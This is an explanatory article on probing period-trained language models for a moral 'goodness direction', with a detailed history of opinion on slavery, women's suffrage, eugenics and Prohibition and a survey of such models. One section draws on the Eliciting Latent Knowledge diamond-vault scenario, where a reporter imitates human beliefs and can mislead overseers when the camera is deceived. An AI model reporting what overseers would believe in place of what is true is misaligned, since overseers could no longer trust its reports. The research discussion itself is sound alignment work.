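# Testing moral directions in language models trained only on historical text

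## The question and the ideas it rests on

Researchers can often find, in a language model's internal numbers, a direction that separates good things from bad ones. It is unclear whether that direction follows the moral opinions in the model's training text or something else. Models trained from scratch only on text dated before a stated year, the cutoff, are useful for studying this question because their training text leaves out the moral changes that came later. Researchers have built several of these period-trained language models, including *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a model of Classical Chinese.

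The simplest version of the test uses a model trained only on text up to 1800. A researcher gives it phrases that people of 1800 and people of today would sort the same way, such as "keeping a promise" and "robbing a traveller", and finds the line along which the good phrases separate from the bad, called the goodness direction. The researcher then gives the model "holding a man as a slave" and checks whether it falls on the good or bad side. Much eighteenth-century print took slavery for granted, and hardly anyone defends it now. The direction agrees with that print if the phrase falls on the good side, and with later opinion if it falls on the bad side, even though the training text stopped before most of that opinion existed.

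No published study appears to have run the whole test as of December 2026, but researchers have done parts of it. They have trained models only on historical text, asked some of them for moral verdicts, as in *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), and looked for moral directions in present-day models.

### What a researcher measures

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each word that could come next in a text. Developers run it on a very large amount of text, the training text, and adjust its internal settings so that it gives higher probabilities to the words that actually follow. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) call this stage pretraining in their widely used textbook, *Speech and Language Processing*. The model learns whatever helps it predict the next word, without anyone writing rules of grammar or morals into it. It will predict the words of a sermon or a trial report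 better if its internal numbers reflect which acts the writers of such texts condemn.

The model turns input text into output probabilities through a series of calculation stages called layers. After each layer, it holds a list of numbers, usually thousands, for each word or piece of a word. This list is called the hidden state. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) explain in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* that the model's answer depends on the hidden state of the last word in the prompt. Just as a pair of numbers marks a point on a sheet of paper, a hidden state marks a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction is an arrow in that space.

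A single number in a hidden state rarely represents anything a person could name, so researchers study all the numbers together with a probe, a simple classifier that works on hidden states. They collect phrases of two known kinds, record the model's hidden state for each phrase, and look for a linear boundary that separates the two kinds. If the same boundary also separates phrases that weren't used to fit it, the hidden states contain the distinction in a form that a simple classifier can read.

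However, a probe can score well by memorising which words go with which label, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes. The model also may not use the information that a probe can read. To show that it does, researchers have to remove the direction from the hidden states and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

### The difference of means

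The plainest way to find a direction is the difference of means, which *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) still counts among the "minimal and standard" methods. The researcher averages the hidden states of the good examples, averages those of the bad examples, and subtracts:

d = μ(good) − μ(bad)

A new phrase with hidden state h then gets the score

score(h) = h · d

which means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding up the results. Dividing the score by the length of d gives the projection of h on d, or how far along the arrow the phrase lies. The division does not change the ranking of phrases. To speak of a good side and a bad side one also needs a dividing point, and a natural choice is the score halfway between the two averages.

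Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used this method to separate true statements from false ones. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, used it for morality, with 48 sentences about good actions and 48 about bad ones. For example, one sentence described smuggling clean water into a war-torn city on foot every night, and another described setting off a nuclear device to cause a tsunami.

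As an invented example, suppose each of a model's hidden states had only two numbers. If the two good examples average (3, 4) and the two bad ones average (−1, 1), subtracting the bad average from the good one gives d = (4, 3).

| Phrase | Role | Hidden state | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| nursing a sick neighbour | good example | (4, 3) | 25 |
| keeping a promise | good example | (2, 5) | 23 |
| robbing a traveller | bad example | (0, 2) | 6 |
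| poisoning a well | bad example | (−2, 0) | −8 |
| holding a man as a slave | new phrase | (3, 1) | 15 |

The good examples score 24 on average and the bad ones −1, so the dividing point is 11.5. The new phrase scores 15 and falls on the good side. If its hidden state were (1, 1), it would score 7 and fall on the bad side.

### Why old text helps

This test is of interest partly because it bears on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on the right goals and values. In *Dialogue*, an exchange published in 2026, the researcher known as davidad argued that recent models have grasped what it means to be good, "rather than merely mirroring human values". The other participant replied that neither humans nor language models have discovered any such thing, and named abortion, eugenics and extreme concentrations of power as questions that a real grasp of goodness should help to answer.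 Which of them is right may matter a great deal. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, argue from humanity's moral record that an AI aligned with human preferences might cause a catastrophe as easily as prevent one, and add that the alternative is not obvious.

In a present-day model, it is hard to tell whether a moral direction tracks goodness or only what the writers of its training text approved of. Researchers can check a truth direction against facts anyone can look up, such as whether a city is in a given country. There is no agreed set of answers for goodness, so they have to check a moral direction against their own judgment or other people's. Cho and colleagues compared their direction with human ratings of 464 moral scenarios and found significant correlations. That is a sensible check, but the people who rate such scenarios today share much of their morality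 with the people who wrote most of a present-day model's training text. A direction that tracked only the writers' approval would therefore pass about as easily as one that tracked goodness.

When a model is trained only on historical text, the moral views in that text differ from the researcher's on at least some questions. A test statement is a reversed item if the period consensus and the later view disagree about it, and a stable item if they agree. "Robbing a traveller" is stable. "Holding a man as a slave" is reversed if writers in the training text mostly accepted slavery, which a researcher has to establish for the particular collection used.

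A present-day model asked to play a person of 1800 would still have two more centuries of moral argument in its training text, and a researcher could not tell which part of that text had shaped the direction. The role-play may also be inaccurate. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, found that giving a present-day model examples of period prose did not make its output match the period's style, though morals could behave differently.

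In the talk *Vintage Large Language Models*, Owain Evans proposed checking period-trained models against later history. A model trained up to 2019 could forecast the years that followed, and one trained up to 1989 could try to reinvent the web or quantum computing. Evans did not propose a moral test, and the idea needs adjusting for morals, because events show whether a forecast was right but moral opinion can change for the worse. "Later view" therefore means only the view that replaced the period consensus. Reversed items can't be used to grade a model's morals, but they can help distinguish between explanations of the direction.

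### Three readings of the direction

On the approval reading, the direction tracks what people in the training text approve of. One would expect this from how developers train these models, since pretraining, in Evans's words, teaches a model "to imitate text, not to say true things". The makers of *Lüshi-1840* warn that their model reproduces its sources' views on gender, ethnicity and social hierarchy. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares raise a related worry about present-day models in *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book on superintelligent AI. They doubt that a model's "goodness" direction is "the real deal" and suggest that it may give too much weight to social consensus. The approval reading predicts that reversed items will score as the period judged them, with slavery among the good things and a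 woman casting a vote among the bad. Items on which the text was divided should score nearer the middle.

The valence reading is that the direction tracks how pleasant or unpleasant something is, whether or not it is a moral matter. Most wrongs hurt somebody, so a set of bad actions is usually also a set of unpleasant ones. Cho and colleagues acknowledge this overlap. They ruled out valence as the explanation for one of their results, a link between moral and economic value, but the direction itself may still reflect valence. Liga and colleagues give a stronger reason to take the valence reading seriously. In all 14 present-day models they examined, the components that influenced the verdict on a theft also influenced the verdict on a rude remark or a risky shortcut. When the prompt did not include the word "morally", those components mattered just as much for phrases about something good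 or bad that merely happened to a person.

On the valence reading, a reversed item's position depends on how pleasant or painful its associations are, not on either moral view. "Holding a man as a slave" should fall on the bad side, because even people who defended slavery wrote about it alongside words for whips, chains and grief. A woman casting a vote should fall near the middle, because it hurts nobody. If a test used only slavery, researchers could therefore mistake associations with suffering for moral foresight, which is one reason to include women's rights.

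The remaining possibility is that the direction tracks what is good, whatever the writers thought. Text from before 1800 could conceivably support this, because many writers agreed that cruelty is wrong, that slaves suffer and that like cases deserve like treatment, and a model might combine these ideas into a conclusion that most of the writers did not draw. The predictions of this goodness reading depend on which moral view is correct. Someone who holds that slavery was as wrong in 1800 as it is now will expect the phrase on the bad side, but need not expect every reversed item to follow the later view, which may be mistaken in places.

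A direction can also combine more than one property. Suppose the first of the invented numbers above stands for approval and the second for pleasantness. The slavery phrase, at (3, 1), is then widely approved of and rather unpleasant. The good and bad examples differed on both properties, a little more on approval, and the phrase came out good. If the researcher had instead used events, with "recovering from a fever" among the good examples and "breaking a leg" among the bad, and the two groups had averaged (2, 5) and (1, 1), the direction would be (1, 4) and the dividing point 13.5. The slavery phrase would then score 7, on the bad side, even though only the examples had changed.

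Marks and Tegmark faced a similar difficulty with truth. The statement "The city of Beijing is in China" is true, and the two names in it are closely associated. "The city of Beijing is not in China" keeps that association but is false. Fitting a probe to plain and negated statements together should therefore weaken the influence of association. Reversed items separate approval from goodness in much the same way, but a researcher who adds them to the examples must first label them good or bad, which decides in advance what the test should find out.

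### What a person would say and what is so

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, drew a distinction that closely fits this problem. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault, using a model that predicts what the security camera will show. Some plans could end with the diamond gone but the camera still showing it in place. The owners want to train a "reporter", a part added to the model to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, but they can train it only on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer.

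Training could produce two different reporters. The "direct translator" translates what the model has worked out about the vault into human terms, so it reports what a person should believe. The "human simulator" predicts what a person would believe after watching the video, and reports that. If the people who supply the answers never make mistakes, the two reporters behave identically on every training case, and it is unclear which one training would produce. If those people do make mistakes, training favours the human simulator, because it copies them. The two reporters give different answers when somebody has deceived the camera.

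Under the approval reading, the goodness direction resembles a human simulator, with the writers of the period in place of the people watching the camera footage, while under the goodness reading it resembles a direct translator. Stable items are like the simple training cases, where both give the same answer. Reversed items are like the cases where the footage is misleading and their answers can differ. If most writers before 1800 were wrong about slavery, training a model to predict their words rewards it for reproducing the error.

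Christiano and colleagues acknowledge a limit to this comparison. They confine their problem to questions with unambiguous answers, such as whether a diamond is in the vault, and they say "How good are the consequences of action A?" falls well outside it. They also discuss an AI that attributes flu to viruses while its overseers attribute it to miasma, or bad air, and conclude that the idea of miasma has too little content to support unambiguous answers. The word "good", as a writer in 1790 used it, might have the same problem. Christiano and colleagues' report distinguishes the two kinds of answer but leaves open whether there is a moral fact for a direct translator to translate.

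### A telephone to Archimedes

Yudkowsky described a version of the problem in 2007. In the essay *Archimedes's Chronophone*, a modern speaker can talk to Archimedes through a device that transmits "cognitive strategies rather than words". If the speaker recommends votes for women after looking up what modern culture recommends, Archimedes hears what his own culture recommends, which is to install a virtuous tyrant. The same happens if the speaker builds a careful philosophical argument for equality before the law, meant to lead a neutral listener to the opinions of the speaker's own era. Archimedes hears an equally careful argument for the privileges of wealthy male landowners.

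Someone who has seriously questioned today's accepted methods can transmit that doubt to Archimedes, who will hear it as doubt about the accepted methods of his own day. Yudkowsky argues that somebody must once have turned against slavery without setting out to. Searching for arguments against slavery cannot explain that change, because anyone who searches for them has already turned against it.

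The difference-of-means recipe is the kind of strategy the chronophone would transmit. A researcher collects acts that people call good and bad, then extends the pattern to new cases. With present-day text, the results seem reasonable to present-day readers. With a period-trained model, the researcher can see what the same steps produce when the text is two centuries older. In the essay, Yudkowsky stipulates a law of physics that determines the outcome. One commenter objected that the device could never work, because no unique relation connects the rationalisations of one age with those of another. A researcher with a period-trained model doesn't need such a relation, because they can apply the same procedure to a different body of text.

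Yudkowsky's rule against constructing arguments for a conclusion already known also applies to the researcher. In the two-number example, changing the example phrases was enough to move slavery from the good side to the bad. A researcher who kept adjusting the phrases until slavery came out as bad would have supplied that answer themselves.

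## What people wrote about slavery and women's rights before opinion changed

A test statement can only be reversed if people at the time largely agreed on the view being reversed. Britain allowed slavery in its colonies until the 1830s, the United States allowed it until 1865, and neither country gave women in general a vote in national elections until the twentieth century. These laws do not show that most writers approved. Writers disagreed about slavery in particular for decades before the law changed, and how much they disagreed depends on the date, the place and the exact claim.

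### Objections to slavery

Some written objections are much older than the laws. The Dutch poet Gerbrand Bredero attacked the slave trade in verse in 1615, according to Discovering Bristol's *The national campaign*. In 1688 four Quakers at Germantown, Pennsylvania, wrote what Mueller's *Protest, 1688* calls the first organised protest against slavery in the Americas. They appealed to the Golden Rule and asked what could be worse than for men to "robb or steal" them away and sell them in strange countries. Their local meeting sent the protest to a regional one, which found the matter too weighty to decide, and the yearly meeting also declined to judge it. The Quakers officially denounced slavery 88 years later.

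The historian Brown writes in *Making Sense of Moral Change* that antislavery feeling was widespread by the 1780s, and perhaps earlier, but that people who were horrified to hear about the slave trade usually went on with their lives. In Brown's account, the American Revolution made this feeling political because each side found it useful to blame the other for slavery.

The British campaign grew quickly after 1787. One early petition, from Manchester, had 10,639 signatures, more than a fifth of the city's population. Understanding Slavery's *Campaigning against Slavery* adds that women could not sign, which would mean that a large share of the city's men did. Formerly enslaved authors wrote for the same readers. Ottobah Cugoano's *Thoughts and Sentiments* (1787) was the first major African contribution to the British campaign in print, according to Recovered Histories' *Anti-Slavery Movement*.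 Olaudah Equiano's autobiography followed in 1789. In 1792, some 400,000 people signed petitions against the slave trade, according to Oldfield's *Popular politics and British anti-slavery* (1998).

Parliament moved more slowly. In 1792 the House of Commons voted to end the slave trade only "gradually", on a proposal by the Scottish politician Henry Dundas. Parliament did not abolish the trade until 25 March 1807, and Mullen (2021), in *Henry Dundas*, counts over two thousand more slaving voyages from British ports from 1793. The United States Congress banned the import of slaves from 1 January 1808. Both countries still allowed people to own slaves. In 1833 Parliament passed the Act that ended slavery in most British colonies, with £20 million in compensation for the owners. In the United States, the states north of Maryland had ended slavery or begun to end it by 1820, while the South kept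 it until the Thirteenth Amendment of 1865.

### What the defenders argued

The approval reading depends on defenders of slavery having expressed approval of it, so their writing matters as much for the test as the critics' does. *Defending the Slave Trade and Slavery in Britain* (Dumas, 2012) examined pamphlets, reviews, plays and every parliamentary debate on the subject from 1783 to 1833. Some authors did present slavery as good for the slaves. Thomas Maxwell Adams argued in 1788 that slaves lived better than Britain's beggars and released prisoners. In 1824 a clergyman, B. Bailey, traced African slavery to God's curse on the descendants of Ham, a son of Noah.

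More often, the defenders wrote about sugar, the navy, property and the danger of revolt. Dumas cites a study of the parliamentary debates which found that abolitionists were twice as likely as their opponents to argue on spiritual and moral grounds, while their opponents were twice as likely to argue from policy. Few men wanted to defend the morality of slaveholding in public. Many defenders opposed slavery in principle, especially after 1807, but still argued for keeping it. Some abolitionists also opposed ending it immediately.

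In British print of the 1820s, a planter's advocate and an abolitionist could both call slavery an evil and disagree about whether to free the slaves immediately. A model trained on that print could therefore place the test item "holding a man as a slave" on the bad side without any moral foresight. "Freeing every slave at once" is a better reversed item for that decade, because many writers on both sides thought it reckless.

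Opinion in the American South moved in the other direction. After the Revolution, many Americans, including quite a few Southerners, hoped that slavery would gradually end, according to Teach US History's *Historical Background on Antislavery*. Then, as demand for cotton rose, the South became more committed to slavery. By 1830 almost nobody in the South spoke openly against it, according to the encyclopedia article *Reform Movements*; most critics had fallen silent or moved north. In 1837 the South Carolina senator John C. Calhoun told the Senate that slavery was "a positive good". Ministers defended it from the Bible, and in the 1850s the Virginian George Fitzhugh claimed, much as Adams had, that slaves lived better than free labourers. Southern texts printed from about 1830 to 1865 therefore come closest to the outright approval that a reversed item needs.

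Even abolitionists shared some views that later opinion rejected. Brown notes that nearly everyone on the European side believed in racial inferiority in some form. Several affiliates of the American Anti-Slavery Society refused to admit Black members, according to Macmillan's *Abolition Gains Ground and Enemies*. Among white writers, the belief that Black people were inferior was more widespread than the belief that slavery was right.

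### Women's rights

Writers on women's rights had far fewer allies at first. In *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman* (1792), Mary Wollstonecraft argued mainly that women lacked education, not reason. She mentioned the vote only briefly, writing that "women ought to have representatives", and expected readers to laugh. In 1867 the philosopher John Stuart Mill, then a member of Parliament, proposed giving women the vote on the same terms as men, and the Commons rejected the proposal by 196 votes to 73. Two years later, in *The Subjection of Women*, Mill called the legal subordination of women wrong in itself and compared a wife's legal position with a slave's. He also described the view he was attacking as "an almost universal opinion", which is useful evidence of the consensus at the time from someone who rejected it.

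Some women opposed women's suffrage in print. In 1889 the novelist Mary Ward, who published as Mrs Humphry Ward, and about a hundred other women signed "An Appeal Against Female Suffrage" in a leading British monthly. They welcomed women's work in education and local government but argued that national politics rested on matters such as war and heavy industry, in which women took no part. Ward later helped lead a national women's league against suffrage. A collection with more women's writing would therefore not necessarily contain more support for suffrage.

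New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893. Britain gave it in 1918 to women over thirty who met a property qualification, and in 1928 to women on the same terms as men. The Nineteenth Amendment did the same across the United States in 1920, although Southern states kept most Black women from voting for decades afterward.

People who opposed slavery did not always support women's rights. In 1840 the American Anti-Slavery Society split after a majority backed a woman, Abigail Kelley, for its business committee. The members who left also wanted immediate emancipation, but they formed a new society that excluded women. A single text by one of them could express the view of slavery that later prevailed and the view of women that was common at the time, so a result for one topic cannot be assumed to hold for the other.

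### Four meanings of consensus

"Most people accepted slavery" can be a claim about law, majority opinion, elite opinion or the share of printed text. Law is what legislatures and courts allowed. Majority opinion is what most of the population thought, including people who left no writing. Elite opinion is what people with office, wealth or social standing thought. The share of printed text is how much of the surviving print took each side. A period-trained model learns only from text, so the approval reading is strictly a claim about print, while historians usually describe the other three.

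Law and opinion can change years apart. Parliament received 519 petitions against the slave trade in 1792, according to the National Library of Scotland, but left the trade legal. Discovering Bristol's *Legislation in Parliament* attributes the eventual abolition of the trade more to supporters in Parliament than to mass support. Elite opinion was divided. The Duke of Clarence, later King William IV, wrote in favour of the trade, while the member of Parliament William Wilberforce wrote against it.

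Majority opinion is the hardest to recover, because nobody ran scientific polls before the 1930s. Petitions help, since people without a vote could sign them, but their numbers also depended on how campaigns were organised. Huzzey and Miller (2020) report in *Petitions, Parliament and Political Culture* that the Commons received 15,808 petitions from 1869 to 1872 for a bill that would let localities ban alcohol. In 1873 it received 35, because the organisation behind the campaign had decided to pause petitioning. Presumably few of the signatories had changed their minds. Opponents could organise too, and UK Parliament's *Petitioning Parliament* notes that both sides sent in petitions on the slave trade. Still, the dataset *Public Petitions to the House of Commons, 1780-1918* sorts over a million petitions by subject, and a researcher could use it to date a shift in opinion without relying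 on books and newspapers.

The clearest example of widely printed views that most people did not yet hold comes from the United States in 1835. The American Anti-Slavery Society, seeking attention as well as converts, posted more than a million pieces of antislavery literature across the country, according to an extract from J. D. Dickey's *The Republic of Violence* published by Time. The great majority of Americans disapproved of the movement. Macmillan's *Organizing against Slavery* reports that American antislavery societies had a quarter of a million members in 1837, under 2 per cent of the population, and that there were more than a hundred serious outbreaks of mob violence against abolitionists and free Black people from 1834 to 1838.

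Opponents of abolition spread abolitionists' words further. Few Northerners read *The Liberator*, William Lloyd Garrison's radical abolitionist newspaper, but Southern editors quoted its fiercest passages to alarm their readers. A count of antislavery sentences in the Southern press would include those quotations, so measuring the balance of opinion in print requires separating what writers quoted from what they endorsed.

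A few people can also produce much of the text. Dumas searched two leading British periodicals up to 1834 for articles on slavery, the slave trade and the West Indies. The *Edinburgh Review*, which leaned towards abolition, had published thirty, and the *Quarterly Review*, which favoured the planters, had published twelve. The abolitionist Henry Brougham wrote nineteen of the thirty. Historians disagree about the wider balance between the two sides. Roger Anstey judged that the abolitionists published more and better work than the planters, while Ian Barrett replied that the planters' side had a different idea of what pamphlets were for.

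The balance in a training collection can also differ from the balance readers met. The million items of 1835 were copies of four publications, and a collection that keeps one copy of each issue would reduce them to a few texts. A pamphlet that sold a hundred copies would count as much as a famous one of the same length. Researchers need to measure the balance in the collection itself, because a general history of the period can only suggest what they may find.

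### Who is missing from print

Enslaved people are the largest group missing from the record on slavery. The books of Cugoano, Equiano and, from 1845, Frederick Douglass are exceptions. After David Walker, a Black writer living in the North, published his *Appeal* in 1829, calling for violent resistance, Southern states passed laws against teaching slaves to read or write. In Brown's judgement, no white abolitionist really asked enslaved people what they wanted for themselves, though the Quaker teacher Anthony Benezet came closest.

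Literacy also limited who could write. Dumas gives an estimate, which she calls unreliable, that 60 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women in England could read and write in the mid-eighteenth century, and far fewer ever published anything. The models show traces of this selection. In *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, the history newsletter *Res Obscura* asked 70 instances of Talkie-1930, a period-trained model, about their age, profession and home. The people they described were overwhelmingly male, often lived in London, and included physicians, journalists and gentlemen.

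Some dissent was not printed at the time, and some was destroyed after printing. In July 1835 a crowd of three thousand in Charleston, South Carolina, burned abolitionist newspapers that had arrived by steamship. The Germantown protest was written in 1688 but stayed in manuscript until a Quaker magazine published it in 1844. A researcher who dates texts by composition would call it early dissent, but a model trained only on books printed before 1800 could have learned nothing from it.

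### Eugenics and Prohibition

Two causes of the early twentieth century help to distinguish moral foresight from a general preference for reform, because reformers won and opinion later turned against both causes. If every reversal in the test were from accepting an old cruelty to supporting a modern right, a direction that favoured reform in general would look like moral foresight.

Eugenics was a programme to improve the human population by controlling who had children. The English scientist Francis Galton coined the word in 1883, and many scientists and social reformers took up the cause. Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilisation law in 1907. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927) the US Supreme Court upheld Virginia's law by eight votes to one, and surgeons sterilised more than 60,000 Americans under such laws. Britain never passed one, although eugenics had eminent supporters there. The writer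 G. K. Chesterton attacked the movement in *Eugenics and Other Evils* (1922), and Pope Pius XI condemned it in 1930. Support collapsed after Nazi Germany used eugenics to justify sterilisation and murder, but some American states kept sterilising people into the 1970s.

Prohibition, the American ban on making, selling and transporting alcoholic drink, took effect in 1920 under the Eighteenth Amendment and lasted until the Twenty-first Amendment repealed it in December 1933. The ban grew out of religious reform movements that also opposed slavery. Teach US History suggests that the same religious commitments led people to support both abolition and temperance, the campaign against drink. In New Zealand, the Women's Christian Temperance Union led the campaign for women's suffrage.

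In 1925, someone who expected reform to keep succeeding could have counted eugenics and Prohibition as reforms alongside women's suffrage. A direction that only tracked support for reform would match later opinion on suffrage but not on the other two. Prohibition is the weaker test because its supporters and opponents argued throughout, and many people who supported repeal still thought drunkenness wrong. A suitable test item would describe selling a glass of beer rather than getting drunk, since later opinion did not come to accept drunkenness.

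### Candidate items

The table covers only British and American print. Weak dissent means isolated writers, moderate dissent means a visible minority, and strong dissent means an organised campaign with its own publications. The ratings are rough starting points for checking a particular training collection.

| Candidate item | Period view | Date range | Written dissent | Later view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
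| Trading in slaves across the Atlantic (Britain) | A lawful and useful trade | Before about 1780 | Weak, then moderate after 1760 | Wrong |
| Holding a man as a slave (British colonies) | Tolerable for now, though often called an evil | About 1787–1833 | Strong | Wrong |
| Holding a man as a slave (American South) | Right, and good for both races | About 1830–1865 | Strong in the North, almost none in the South | Wrong |
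| Freeing every slave at once | Reckless and unfair to owners | Britain to about 1830, United States to the 1860s | Moderate, then strong | Right |
| Treating Black people as inferior | Natural, even to many abolitionists | Before about 1900 | Weak to moderate, often by Black authors | Wrong |
| A woman voting for a national legislature | Improper, or not worth discussing | Before about 1900 | Weak before the 1860s, strong by 1900 | Right |
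| Sterilising people judged unfit | Humane and scientific, to many educated writers | About 1907–1935 | Moderate | Wrong |
| Selling a glass of beer (United States) | A crime, and to many a moral wrong | 1920–1933 | Strong | Acceptable |

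## Language models trained only on dated text

To test a reversed item, a researcher needs a model whose training text covers the years when the period consensus held and ends before the later view replaced it. For "holding a man as a slave" in British print, the text should end before the organised campaign began in 1787. Most period-trained models in English have cutoffs between 1875 and 1946, and the few with earlier cutoffs are small.

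Developers measure a model's size in parameters, the internal settings that training adjusts, and its training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) applies a common rule of about 20 tokens per parameter. By that rule, a million words is enough for a model with only about a hundred thousand parameters, so a shortage of old text also limits how large a model can usefully be.

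### The available models

The largest of these models is Talkie-1930, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026, *Introducing talkie*) trained on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and case law from before 1931. For comparison, they trained a twin with the same architecture and amount of computation on FineWeb, a collection of modern web pages. On average Talkie scored lower than its twin on standard tests, but removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The team has released both models and a version of Talkie adapted for conversation on talkie-lm, its page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. It hoped to release a larger model, comparable to OpenAI's GPT-3, in the summer of 2026, but does not appear to have done so as of December.

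In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) built TypewriterLM from 54 billion tokens of English dated 1700 to 1913. Almost 98 per cent of the text comes from digitised books in Harvard Library's collections, and most of it dates from the nineteenth century. The model has 32 layers, and each hidden state is a list of 4,096 numbers.

*History LLMs*, by Göttlich, Loibner and Voth at the University of Zurich, describes Ranke-4B, a family of models whose training text ends at different dates. A researcher could compare them to see whether a moral direction shifts as later text is added. According to daily.dev's summary of the project page, the team has promised to publish its training text, code and model checkpoints, with controlled access to sensitive material.

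Individual developers built many of the other models. The developer mhla trained a sibling of GPT-1900 on books and American newspapers from before 1905 (*GPT-1905*). Mr. Chatterbox was trained on 28,035 Victorian books from the British Library, and Willison (2026) describes it as weak in *Mr. Chatterbox is a (weak) Victorian-era ethically trained model you can run*. TimeCapsuleLLM was trained only on texts from London. The project's description, *TimeCapsule LLM*, reports that an early version answered "Who art Henry?" with "I know that man, I have did not a black, the storm."

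| Model | Parameters | Training text | Cutoff | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 1930 | Public |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens | 1913 | Public |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939, 1946 | Release promised |
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | About 22 billion tokens, going by its file name | 1900 | Public |
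| GPT-1905 | 3.29 billion | About 40 billion tokens | 1905 | Public |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1.2 billion | London texts from 1800 | 1875 | Public |
| Lüshi-1840 | 983 million | 1.28 billion characters of Classical Chinese | 1840 | Release promised |
| GPT-1914 | 774 million | 26.5 billion tokens | 1914 | Code and data public |
| Wieszcz-XIX | 47 to 349 million | 3.1 billion words of Polish | 1918 | Public |
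| Mr. Chatterbox | 340 million | 2.93 billion tokens | 1899 | Public |
| London tutorial models | 117 and 354 million | London texts from 1500 | 1850 | Tutorial |
| presci-6L256d | 17.7 million | 306 English texts | 1543 | Private when announced |

A researcher can fit a probe with only a downloadable model, but needs the training text to measure how much of it took each side of a moral question. Luo and colleagues released their training text, but Talkie's developers had not released theirs as of April 2026, according to Willison.

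The smaller models may be too weak to test. Luo and colleagues gave several models ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice test of school science on which guessing scores about 25 per cent. TimeCapsuleLLM scored 30 per cent, GPT-1900 37, TypewriterLM 43 and Talkie 56, while Qwen3-4B, a modern model less than a third of Talkie's size, scored 77. If researchers can't find a goodness direction in a model that barely beats guessing, the reason might be the model's general weakness rather than anything specific to morals.

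Unfamiliar wording explains some of the difference. Luo and colleagues rewrote part of a common-sense test in the prose of about 1800. The rewrite raised TypewriterLM's score from 36 to 40 per cent and lowered Qwen3-4B's from 66 to 54. Moral test phrases should therefore also use the language of the period.

### Which cutoffs fit which reversals

The next table matches the English-language projects above, and Ranke-4B, to some of the changes described in the previous section. It lists a model only if its training text also covers at least part of the period when the earlier view prevailed.

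| Change | Date | Models that stop before it |
|---|---|---|
| Britain abolishes its slave trade | 1807 | None of these |
| Britain ends slavery in most of its colonies | 1833 | None of these |
| The United States abolishes slavery | 1865 | London tutorial models |
| Britain gives some women the vote | 1918 | TimeCapsuleLLM, Mr. Chatterbox, GPT-1900, GPT-1905, GPT-1914, TypewriterLM, Ranke-4B (1913) |
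| The United States bars denial of the vote by sex | 1920 | The same models |
| The United States repeals Prohibition | 1933 | Talkie-1930, Ranke-4B (1929) |
| Support for eugenics collapses | 1940s | Talkie-1930, Ranke-4B (1929, 1933, 1939) |

Talkie's cutoff is 65 years after American abolition and ten years after the Nineteenth Amendment, so researchers can't use it to test either as a future event. Much of its text was written when slavery was already illegal and widely condemned, so "holding a man as a slave" is probably a stable item for Talkie. The same caution applies to the conversational version's moral verdicts on such matters.

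Women's suffrage is the best match between the available models and the historical record, but a cutoff just before the law changed still leaves years of campaigning in the training text. Researchers therefore have to choose between a more capable model and one trained on text with a clearer consensus. TimeCapsuleLLM's text stops in 1875, when organised support for suffrage was much weaker, but it is also the weakest model on the science questions. TypewriterLM is more capable, but its text includes the first thirteen years of the twentieth-century campaign.

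Prohibition and eugenics suit Talkie better in principle, but the later material known to have reached it comes from the same years as those two reversals, as its developers' examples below show.

### Models early enough to test abolition

desigeek (2025) built the two London tutorial models as a learning project, using texts dated 1500 to 1850. They stop before American abolition, but London print of the 1840s came from a country that had already ended slavery in most of its colonies. It cannot stand in for the Southern print that defended slavery as a positive good.

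wal.sh's *presci-6L256d* describes an English model with a much earlier cutoff, trained on texts composed before 1543, the year Copernicus published his theory that the Earth goes round the Sun. The model is less than a seven-hundredth of Talkie's size. Britain's Atlantic slave trade had not begun by then, so the texts contain no debate about it and no consensus to reverse.

Lüshi-1840 is larger, but its coverage in practice stops nearer 1820, because the court chronicles that dominate its later material end there. Its developer also trained a 294-million-parameter model on books from before 1644. Neither model can show how British writers thought about slavery. Testing them would require moral reversals from Chinese history, such as the change in views on binding girls' feet, and a separate study of what Chinese writers thought at the time. *Lüshi-1840* mentions small models that Fittschen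 and colleagues trained on five periods of English, which might suit a rough first comparison.

Training a small model is cheap. Kocur spent about $104 on three Polish models, and Constantin (2026, *Making a vintage LLM from scratch*) spent about $80 on a project that produced a 340-million-parameter English model with a cutoff of 1900. The shortage of text is harder to overcome. Early English Books Online, a collection of mostly pre-1700 print, supplied the ProgressGym project with 60,221 documents averaging 115,688 characters, or about 7 billion characters in total and perhaps 1.7 billion tokens. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model of about 87 million parameters, less than a hundredth of Talkie's size. Developers could add eighteenth-century books and repeat the same text during training, as Luo and colleagues did about two and a half times. Even so, a model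 with a cutoff of 1787 would probably be small.

Scanning errors make the shortage worse. Old text has to be converted by optical character recognition (OCR), software that turns a picture of a page into letters. OCR often fails on faded type and complicated layouts. Levine and colleagues show a scan of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* in which "the Emerald City" ends in a 4 and stray symbols break up whole sentences. They trained models on conventional OCR text and on human transcriptions of the same works. For the same amount of computation, the models trained on OCR text achieved only 30 per cent of the performance of those trained on transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised that to about 70 per cent.

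Kocur checked a sample of the Polish collection by hand and found that 45 per cent of the passages were too damaged to correct. Where the text was legible, only 0.68 per cent of characters were wrong. Newer software that combines image recognition with a language model reads old pages more accurately, but Levine and colleagues found that it tends to insert modern facts, which defeats the purpose of training only on text from before a cutoff date.

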